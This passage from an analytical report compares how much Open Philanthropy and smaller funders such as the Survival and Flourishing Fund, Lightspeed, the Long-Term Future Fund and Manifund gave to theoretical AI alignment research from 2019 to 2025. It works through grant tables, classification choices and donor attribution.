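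Open Philanthropy's pages on ARC are even shorter. For the first grant, it described ARC as developing alignment strategies that industry could adopt today and that would scale to future systems. For the second, it described techniques for existing machine-learning systems in similar terms. Both times, Open Philanthropy described ARC's aims but did not assess its theoretical work or mention the evaluations team.

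Oliver Habryka has criticised Open Philanthropy for explaining too little. In a conversation published by Austin Chen, *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he praised GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy partly grew, for letting donors follow its reasoning. He thought this openness was one reason Moskovitz had trusted the people who built Open Philanthropy, and that the organisation had since largely given it up. He also argued that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge. In his view, staff who published their own research had kept Open Philanthropy on track, but staff no longer did this.

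Habryka had an interest in making this claim, because he was about to launch a competing way for donors to give. The MIRI pages partly support him, since Open Philanthropy gave reasons for its reservations in 2016 but referred to a committee when it made the much larger grant in 2020. Still, the 2020 page contains more explanation than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, which gives no reasons for its grants. There is also a fair case for using a committee, because MIRI kept most of its results private, which left little for a public assessment to cite, and combining several people's judgements makes a grant less dependent on one enthusiast or sceptic.

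MIRI's leaders answered doubts like those of 2016 by arguing that precise results come late in a new field. At the end of 2020, they reported that the research begun in 2017 had largely failed. Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI still had about a year left at that point.

### What moves the totals

Open Philanthropy's core total is much more fragile than the small funders' totals because it depends on one organisation. Each row changes one decision.

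| Decision | Core total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|
| As classified | $10.4M | $11.9M |
| MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants count as mixed | $0 | $11.9M |
| Half of MIRI's 2020 grant counts as mixed, for 2021 | $6.5M | $11.9M |
| The part of the 2017 grant spent in 2019 and 2020 is added | $12.5M | $14.1M |
| Delo's contribution is left out | $8.9M | $10.4M |
| ARC's November 2022 grant counts as core after the evaluations team left | $10.9M | $11.9M |
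| The MATS grants count as mixed | $10.4M | $16.8M |
| 1 per cent of the 2025 grants went to core theory | $14.4M | $15.9M |

The row that counts MIRI's grants as mixed may well be right, because much of its work in those years was engineering. One could also count only the share of MIRI's budget that paid for its agent foundations team. That share was roughly 9 to 16 per cent in 2022, which would be $0.9 million to $1.7 million of the 2019 and 2020 grants. The share was probably lower in 2020, when MIRI's budget was larger.

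Open Philanthropy gave $10.4 million to an organisation trying to work out the foundations of alignment. The amount it spent on mathematics about agents is probably closer to $1 million or $2 million, plus some part of ARC's grants.

### Theory as a share of AI safety spending

McAleese counts about $336 million in Open Philanthropy grants for AI safety up to the end of 2023. Of this, $46 million was for 2023, which leaves about $290 million for the earlier years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI and ARC $16.1 million in those earlier years, or 5.6 per cent of the $290 million. This includes MIRI's grants from 2016 and 2017.

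Theory's share of the listed grants drops sharply after 2022. Open Philanthropy's listed AI safety grants from 2023 to 2025 total about $510 million, and none of the theory grants identified here are from those years. The table certainly misses some theory money. Jesse Hoogland named Coefficient Giving as a funder of Timaeus, a mixed group, and those grants are not in the table. Still, theory would have needed more than $28 million over the three years to keep its earlier share.

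From 2019 to 2025, the broad total is about 1.5 per cent of roughly $800 million. The $800 million includes grants made before 2019. Excluding them would raise the share to 1.7 per cent if they came to $100 million. The $800 million also depends heavily on the uncertain figure of $400 million for 2025.

Open Philanthropy's support for theory mattered more in 2020 than these percentages suggest, because the field was small. Toby Ord estimated that total AI safety spending that year was $10 million to $50 million. One year of the 2020 grant to MIRI, $3.85 million, would have been 8 to 39 per cent of that.

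### What the database leaves out

The 2025 figure counts only publicly listed grants. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the digest that supplied the figure, the amount of unpublished AI safety giving is unknown. The digest puts the organisation's giving across all causes at around $1 billion that year, so the unpublished part could be large.

Grants become public some time after the decision, so entries for late 2025 may still be missing. For example, Good Ventures dates the 2020 MIRI grant to February, but MIRI announced it on 27 April. A list of grants also would not normally include research bought under contract.

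Some of Open Philanthropy's spending on theory is also included in its funding for larger programmes. When it paid for a theorist to spend a few months at MATS, the database lists that money only as part of the funding for MATS. Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund also paid some theorists, but those payments are already counted in that fund's totals.

Open Philanthropy's staff can also recommend grants to donors other than Good Ventures, as the Manifund regrantor Thomas Larsen noted about the acausal project. Grants paid for by those donors might not appear on Good Ventures' list.

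### Dustin Moskovitz in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

Dustin Moskovitz has also started to fund theory outside Open Philanthropy, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in the fund's 2025 round. For 2026, the fund lists "Jaan Tallinn & Dustin Moskovitz" as the source in about 70 rows, each with two amounts. The amounts for Dovetail, which works on agent foundations, are $19,000 and $1,000,000.

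The list doesn't show which amount is whose, but the order of the names suggests that Tallinn's comes first. The matching pledges support this. Twenty-two of the joint rows include a pledge, and it always belongs to the first amount. Tallinn also made pledges in seventeen rows that name only him, while no row shows Moskovitz making one.

The size of the round offers a weaker check. When the round opened, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as the donor and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million. If the first amounts are Tallinn's, his grants and pledges total about $34 million and Moskovitz's grants about $29 million. If the order is reversed, Tallinn's total rises to about $44 million, above the estimate. However, the fund often exceeds its estimates. Its main 2024 round distributed $19.86 million against a forecast of $5 million to $15 million, according to *SFF Grant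 & Application Announcements*.

The table applies the usual classes to the 2026 round, in thousands of dollars, with the first amount as Tallinn's.

| Recipient | Class | Tallinn, grants | Tallinn, pledges | Moskovitz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | Core | 19 | – | 1,000 | 1,019 |
| Eisenstat | Core | 65 | – | 435 | 500 |
| James Payor | Core | 9 | – | 198 | 207 |
| AFFINE | Core | 37 | – | 166 | 203 |
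| **Core total** | | **130** | – | **1,799** | **1,929** |
| ACS | Mixed | 730 | 228 | 622 | 1,580 |
| Timaeus | Mixed | 369 | 316 | 144 | 829 |
| Simplex | Mixed | 250 | – | 397 | 647 |
| Topos Institute | Mixed | 6 | 418 | 219 | 643 |
| PIBBSS | Mixed | 82 | 482 | – | 564 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | Mixed | 44 | – | 82 | 126 |
| **Mixed total** | | **1,481** | **1,444** | **1,464** | **4,389** |

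On this reading, Moskovitz supplied 93 per cent of the core money and a third of the mixed money. About 6 per cent of what he gave in the round went to core theory. A few other grants, such as those for Iliad and a new alignment journal, might count as mixed if their labels were more detailed.

His money seems to have partly replaced Tallinn's. Eisenstat, Payor and AFFINE received $1,039,000 from Tallinn in 2025. In 2026 they received $910,000, only $111,000 of it from Tallinn. Dovetail accounts for the rest of the core money. John Wentworth, David Lorell and CORAL received a total of $628,000 in 2025 and have no entries for 2026.

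Each donor chooses which Recommenders to back, so a lopsided split between the two donors doesn't show that one of them cares more about theory. In the earlier example, one donor trusted Ana and Ben equally, and the mathematicians at Lemma received $66,667. If two donors had $100,000 each, and one backed Ana while the other backed Ben, Lemma would receive the same amount, but all of it would come from Ana's backer. Moskovitz may have given more weight to Recommenders who valued theory. Dovetail's exact $1,000,000 could also be a cap or a manual adjustment.

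The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not seem to have explained how Moskovitz joined, but he probably came in late. When Chen and Habryka spoke, before the middle of the year, they were still discussing how Habryka's new platform might attract donors other than Tallinn. The S-Process also allows donors to join late, because they can see the simulated grants before deciding at the end how much to give or whether to withdraw.

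One of the round's Recommenders wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the round had more money than before, but also more than 200 applications to evaluate. Recommenders are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. This Recommender spends far longer than that, but a dense mathematical proposal is still likely to depend on a Recommender who already knows the work.

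The list names Moskovitz himself and mentions neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. If the period extended to 2026, these grants would count as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's under the rule for pass-through money. Moskovitz's separate gift of $10 million to MIRI in early 2026 would count as neither core nor mixed, because MIRI's theorists had left. He may also fund more theory through Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, which also uses the S-Process. The announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, tentatively lists about $5 million from him for a first round, with recommendations due by 23 October 2026.

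## The combined total and the comparison with Open Philanthropy

The four small funders spent about $6.0 million on core theory from 2019 to 2025, while Open Philanthropy's identified grants total $10.4 million. If mixed theory is counted in full, the small funders spent more, about $17.7 million compared with Open Philanthropy's $11.9 million. Most of Open Philanthropy's money went to MIRI in 2019 and 2020, so the comparison also depends on the years included.

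### Adding the four funders

Each cell gives the core total and then the broad total, in thousands of dollars.

| Year | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Lightspeed Grants | Long-Term Future Fund | Manifund | Overlap | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 / 50 | – | 91 / 203 | – | – | 91 / 253 |
| 2020 | 883 / 1,276 | – | 130 / 242 | – | – | 1,013 / 1,518 |
| 2021 | 0 / 450 | – | 255 / 453 | – | – | 255 / 903 |
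| 2022 | 170 / 4,474 | – | 400 / 1,019 | – | – | 570 / 5,493 |
| 2023 | 55 / 870 | 859 / 1,520 | 419 / 912 | 31 / 176 | −55 / −153 | 1,309 / 3,324 |
| 2024 | 300 / 1,789 | – | 408 / 922 | 31 / 112 | – | 739 / 2,823 |
| 2025 | 1,667 / 4,178 | – | 195 / 435 | 40 / 135 | – | 1,902 / 4,748 |
| **Total** | **3,075 / 13,087** | **859 / 1,520** | **1,898 / 4,186** | **102 / 422** | **−55 / −153** | **5,879 / 19,062** |

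Lightspeed's figures are the low estimates, which exclude its eight unclear grants. Manifund's include an estimated $62,000 for regrants made before April 2025, split equally here between 2023 and 2024. Some rows differ by one because of rounding.

Annual core spending passed $1 million in only three years. MIRI accounted for most of it in 2020, Lightspeed's single round for most in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to individuals for most in 2025.

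Two adjustments remain, for the Long-Term Future Fund's withheld grants and for matching pledges.

| Step | Core total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|
| Add the funders' own totals | 5,934 | 19,215 |
| Subtract the Lightspeed overlap (55 / 153) | 5,879 | 19,062 |
| Add theory among the withheld grants (126 / 281) | 6,005 | 19,343 |
| Subtract all matching pledges (0 / 1,618) | 6,005 | 17,725 |

The third step assumes that the Long-Term Future Fund's withheld grants had the same share of theory as the grants it described.

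The last step is deliberately conservative, because some groups probably claimed at least part of their pledges. If the theory groups claimed half, the broad total would be $18.5 million. The comparisons below use $17.7 million, which excludes money that depended on recipients finding other donors.

Some ordinary grants also went unpaid. The figures from Bergal, Zhang and colleagues imply that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about 94 per cent of what it recommended in the 16 months to April 2023. If it paid its theory grants at that rate throughout, the core total would fall by $131,000 and the broad total by $289,000. These reductions would almost exactly offset the addition for withheld grants.

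### The choices that matter most

The next table ranks the choices by the largest change, in millions of dollars, that each makes to either total. The starting totals are $6.0 million for core theory and $17.7 million for the broad total.

| Choice | Core total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|
| Count the Center on Long-Term Risk, Andrew Critch and CHAI as mixed | 0 | +5.7 |
| Count ARC's 2022 grant as core | +2.2 | 0 |
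| Count ARC's 2022 grant as neither | 0 | −2.2 |
| Count only a quarter of Topos's grants | 0 | −2.0 |
| Count the theory groups' matching pledges in full | 0 | +1.6 |
| Count MIRI's 2025 pledge as mixed | 0 | +1.6 |
| Count only the Long-Term Future Fund's identified grants | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Count Lightspeed's eight unclear grants as core | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Count MIRI's 2020 grants as mixed | −0.9 | 0 |
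| Count the Long-Term Future Fund's 16 unclear entries as core | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Count the five recipients judged mainly by name as neither | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Apply the regrants' theory share to the rest of Manifund's 2025 volume | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Use the amounts recipients were due, where speculation grants exceeded recommendations | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Leave out the withheld grants | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Leave the Lightspeed overlap in | +0.1 | +0.2 |

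Secrecy and double counting between lists are the smallest sources of uncertainty in the core total, and together they move it by about 3 per cent. Whether a given organisation does theory matters far more, and the grant lists don't contain enough information to decide this for ARC, Topos and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

A reasonable range for core theory is $5.1 million to $8.6 million. The low end treats MIRI's 2020 grants as mixed. The high end counts all the unclear grants at Lightspeed and the Long-Term Future Fund as core, and adds $960,000 of ARC's 2022 grant, the share suggested by ARC's spending that year. The broad total could be from $15.7 million to $26.7 million. The low end counts only a quarter of Topos's money. The high end includes the unclear grants, the theory groups' pledges and the $5.7 million for the borderline recipients in the first row. It is probably much too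 high, because it treats everything those organisations did as theory.

### Money that passed through two funders

Jaan Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund $2.85 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's cumulative list shows. The list has three gifts, of $675,000 and $1,417,000 in 2021 and $692,000 in 2023. The 2023 figure combines $564,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own round with $128,059 from Lightspeed's second tranche. It leaves out $69,600 from Lightspeed's first tranche, which is also missing from the other rows affected by Lightspeed.

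Open Philanthropy gave more, but its grants were shared with a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2022) records $7,783,000 over two years for the two funds. A second Good Ventures entry is for $3,150,000, including $150,000 for operating costs. That grant is probably the May 2023 support mentioned in Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023), which records a further $5,026,513 that December. The three entries total $15.96 million, and none is broken down by fund.

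The December grant can be divided with some confidence. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with an offer to add $2 to every $1 that other people donated, up to $3.5 million per fund. calebp wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* that the change was meant to make the funds more independent of Open Philanthropy. According to a later note on the same page, by 21 December the Long-Term Future Fund had used its full $3.5 million and the Infrastructure Fund had reached $1.3 million. The total is $4.8 million, close to the December figure.

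Splitting the regranting money in the two earlier grants equally gives the Long-Term Future Fund another $5.4 million, for a total of about $8.9 million. The 2022 figures give some support for an equal split. McAleese puts Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's money that year at about 40 per cent, and calebp puts the fund's grants at about $10 million. Together these imply that Open Philanthropy gave about $4 million, close to half of the 2022 grant ($3.9 million). Its total contribution could still have been as low as $3.5 million, if the Infrastructure Fund received all the regranting money, or as high as $14.3 million, if the Long-Term Future Fund did.

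McAleese's figure of $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 may be the $3.15 million grant. If so, part of it belonged to the Infrastructure Fund.

The record for Manifund is much less complete, because its page on regranting names the regrantors and their grants but not the donors who supplied the budgets. Tallinn gave the site $90,000 in general support in 2024, equal to less than 2 per cent of the $5.1 million that regrantors have given away. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $1,241,000 in 2023 for Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, through the same charity that runs Manifund. The Fund's entry names the company, so it isn't evidence about the regranting budgets.

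Manifund's users also gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund, through a project page of the same name that collected donations during the matching offer. A donor who gave $1,000 there would have brought in $2,000 from Open Philanthropy, and the fund would have had $3,000 to grant. Adding up Manifund's donations, Open Philanthropy's grants and the Long-Term Future Fund's grants would give $6,000, although researchers would have received $3,000 at most.

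The theory totals avoid this problem because they include only the final grant. At the Long-Term Future Fund's usual share, about $195 of that $3,000 would go to core theory, and the totals would count it once, under that fund.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $530,000 in 2024 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, another grantmaker in the field. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund is not one of the four grantmakers counted here, so the totals omit any theoretical work it funded.

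### Whose money it was

Counting final grants shows who chose the research, but working out who paid for it takes a different calculation. Gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund go into a common pool, so nobody can say which donor paid for a particular theorist. The simplest assumption is that each donor paid for every grant in proportion to their share of the pool.

The Long-Term Future Fund granted about $27.6 million from 2021 to 2025, made up of $17.5 million in its reports, $1.9 million withheld and $8.2 million estimated for the missing periods. Tallinn's $2.85 million is 10 per cent of the total, and Open Philanthropy's estimated $8.9 million is 32 per cent. The table applies these percentages to the fund's theory grants from 2021 onwards. It attributes earlier grants to "other donors", because all the gifts above date from 2021 or later.

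Tallinn is the listed source of all Lightspeed's grants, although he may have had smaller partners. He also supplied nearly all the Survival and Flourishing Fund's theory money, including what it paid from its own account, which began with his gift. The rest came from Jed McCaleb, who gave $40,000 to MIRI and $144,000 to Topos in 2020. Amounts are in thousands of dollars and exclude matching pledges.

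| Original donor | Core theory | Share | Broad total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 4,025 | 67% | 13,067 | 74% |
| Other donors to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1,258 | 21% | 2,758 | 16% |
| Open Philanthropy | 580 | 10% | 1,294 | 7% |
| Donors to Manifund | 102 | 2% | 422 | 2% |
| Jed McCaleb | 40 | 1% | 184 | 1% |
| **Total** | **6,005** | | **17,725** | |

About two thirds of the core money and almost three quarters of the broad total came from one person. Open Philanthropy's share is less certain. Its gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund may have covered between 13 and 52 per cent of the fund's spending, which would put its core contribution between $0.2 million and $0.9 million.

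Spreading each gift evenly across five years also hides changes in who was paying. Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from anyone who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field, and Tallinn did in 2023, so filling the match probably took $1.75 million from other donors. Adding Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million and Tallinn's $0.76 million gives about $6.0 million, 58 per cent of it from Open Philanthropy. If this money paid for John Wentworth's $200,000 grant in early 2024, about $116,000 of that grant came from Open Philanthropy, rather than the $64,000 implied by the average.

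Open Philanthropy paid part of the Long-Term Future Fund's costs and also had influence over it. It paid for the operations of all four EA Funds, about $700,000 a year by calebp's estimate. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund from February 2021, joined Open Philanthropy two months later and held both positions until the 2023 changes. Her supervisor at Open Philanthropy sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds.

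The fund and Open Philanthropy still made separate decisions. In the July 2021 report, Bergal warned that a grant from the fund did not indicate anything about an applicant's chances with Open Philanthropy. Several of the managers who chose grants had no role at Open Philanthropy, including Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant to Vanessa Kosoy. Open Philanthropy may never have considered most of these applicants. In the same 2023 update, Claire Zabel wrote for Open Philanthropy that the fund supported valuable projects that her organisation "didn't encounter".

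### Core against core, broad against broad

The next table compares the small funders' grants with Open Philanthropy's theory grants, in millions of dollars. Each grant counts toward the total of the funder that made it, so the money Open Philanthropy gave to the Long-Term Future Fund appears on the small funders' side.

| Years | Measure | Small funders | Open Philanthropy | Larger funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
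| 2019–2020 | Core | 1.1 | 10.4 | Open Philanthropy, 9.4 times |
| 2021–2025 | Core | 4.9 | 0 | Small funders |
| **2019–2025** | **Core** | **6.0** | **10.4** | **Open Philanthropy, 1.7 times** |
| 2019–2020 | Broad | 1.8 | 10.4 | Open Philanthropy, 5.8 times |
| 2021–2025 | Broad | 16.0 | 1.5 | Small funders, 10.5 times |
| **2019–2025** | **Broad** | **17.7** | **11.9** | **Small funders, 1.5 times** |

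The result for the whole period combines two opposite situations. In 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy made two grants to MIRI that were larger than everything the small funders gave to core theory in seven years. It made no identifiable core grants after that. The small funders would look like the only source of core funding if the period started in 2021, and marginal if it ended in 2020.

Adjusting for inflation increases Open Philanthropy's lead on core theory, because its grants came early. In 2025 dollars, its lead would be about 2 to 1 instead of 1.7 to 1.

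Counting Open Philanthropy's estimated share of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants as its own spending does not change which side leads. Open Philanthropy's lead on core theory becomes twofold, at $10.9 million to the small funders' $5.4 million. The small funders' lead on the broad total shrinks from 1.5 times to 1.25 times, at $16.4 million to $13.2 million. After 2020, the small funders still lead by about seven to one on core theory and five to one on the broad total.

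The comparison changes slightly when made by donor. If we leave out Ben Delo's $1.46 million and add the gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund, Good Ventures paid about $9.5 million for core theory and $11.7 million in the broad total, while Tallinn paid $4.0 million and $13.1 million. Tallinn alone therefore spent more than Good Ventures in the broad total.

### How easily the answer changes

Open Philanthropy spent more than the small funders on core theory only if MIRI counts as a theory organisation in 2019 and 2020. If every funder's grants to MIRI from those years count as mixed, Open Philanthropy's core total falls to zero and the small funders' total falls to $5.1 million. If only the part of MIRI that worked on agent foundations counts as core theory, Open Philanthropy spent $0.9 million to $1.7 million and the small funders spent $5.2 million to $5.3 million, three to six times as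 much.

The middle option is a rough estimate, but it is probably closest to what the money funded. If MIRI is classified as core, Open Philanthropy spent more than the small funders.

The small funders lead on the broad total, but that comparison favors them because it counts more of their grantees. Their total includes Topos, Timaeus and many smaller mixed groups, while Open Philanthropy's includes only MIRI and ARC, even though Open Philanthropy has also funded Timaeus. For MIRI and ARC alone, which both totals cover, the small funders gave $3.3 million and Open Philanthropy gave $11.9 million, or 3.6 times as much.

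One way to judge the gap is by how much missing money would close it. Open Philanthropy's listed AI safety grants for 2023 to 2025 total about $510 million.

| Small funders' lead | Size of lead | Share of the $510 million needed to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Core theory, 2021–2025 | $4.9M | 1.0% |
| Broad total, 2021–2025 | $14.4M | 2.8% |
| Broad total, 2019–2025 | $5.9M | 1.1% |

These percentages are small. Open Philanthropy gave 5.6 per cent of its AI safety money to MIRI and ARC before 2023, so it could easily have spent 1 per cent on some kind of theory afterwards. The broad lead for the whole period is the least secure, because a few grants to mixed groups like Timaeus would erase it. Closing the core gap would take about $5 million for people who mainly write definitions and proofs, and there were few of them to fund, so a shortfall that large is less likely, though one or two university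 groups could account for much of it.

### Theory as a share of each funder's AI safety money

The small funders devoted a much larger share of their budgets to theory than Open Philanthropy did. They spent about $121 million on AI safety from 2019 to 2025, a total that has to be assembled from separate figures.

| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed, to 2023 | $53.0M |
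| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $13.2M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025, midpoint | $29.4M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, two thirds of all its grants | $20.3M |
| Manifund, 2023–2025 | $8.3M |
| Tallinn's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund | −$2.9M |
| **Total** | **$121.3M** |

The two-thirds figure is McAleese's judgement for the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 grants, applied to all years. Manifund's amount is slightly too high because it includes everything on the site in 2025.

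| | Core theory | Broad total |
|---|---|---|
| Small funders, share of $121M | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| Open Philanthropy, share of $800M | 1.3% | 1.5% |

By this measure, the small funders gave theory about four times as high a priority as Open Philanthropy did counting only core theory, and ten times as high on the broad total. Open Philanthropy's shares are slightly too low, because the $800 million includes some grants from before 2019.

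Comparing shares is somewhat unfair to a large funder. From 2023 to 2025, the small funders spent about 4.3 per cent of their AI safety money on core theory. The same share of Open Philanthropy's $510 million would have been $22 million, but all the core theorists identified earlier cost only about $12 million over those three years, or $4.1 million a year. To match the small funders' share, Open Philanthropy would have had to create new theory groups. That is possible with a few years' notice, but it's a different task from supporting existing theorists.

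### Whether the small funders sustained theory

After 2020, the small funders were the main institutional source of identified grants for core theory, and they made such grants every year. Without them, the public record would include almost no philanthropic grants to Wentworth, Kosoy, Sam Eisenstat or James Payor. The claim that small funders sustained theory is strongest for people like these, who worked alone or in very small groups.

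It is weak for MIRI and ARC, which relied mainly on other funding. Even for the theorists outside ARC, the small funders' core grants in 2024 and 2025 covered only a little over half of the estimated cost.

The funding was also unsteady. Core spending fell from $1.0 million in 2020 to $255,000 in 2021, and the recovery in 2023 relied on Lightspeed, which has not run another round. Nearly a third of the seven-year core total came in 2025. A theorist planning a career in 2021 could not have counted on the later funding.

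The small funders were also less independent than the label suggests. Without Tallinn's money, the core total for 2019 to 2025 would be $2.0 million, most of it from the Long-Term Future Fund. The four channels used different evaluators, which gave an unusual research plan several chances to find a supporter, but three of the channels would have lost funding at once if Tallinn had lost interest in AI safety.

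It is harder to say what would have happened without the small funders. Open Philanthropy might have paid for some of the same researchers, particularly those with university posts or a record at MIRI. It would probably have passed over many of the others, because it had doubts about MIRI's research and that kind of work is difficult to judge. Some theorists would presumably have found jobs at AI companies, where the work is mostly experimental, and a few could have lived on savings or private gifts, as some people in the field already did.
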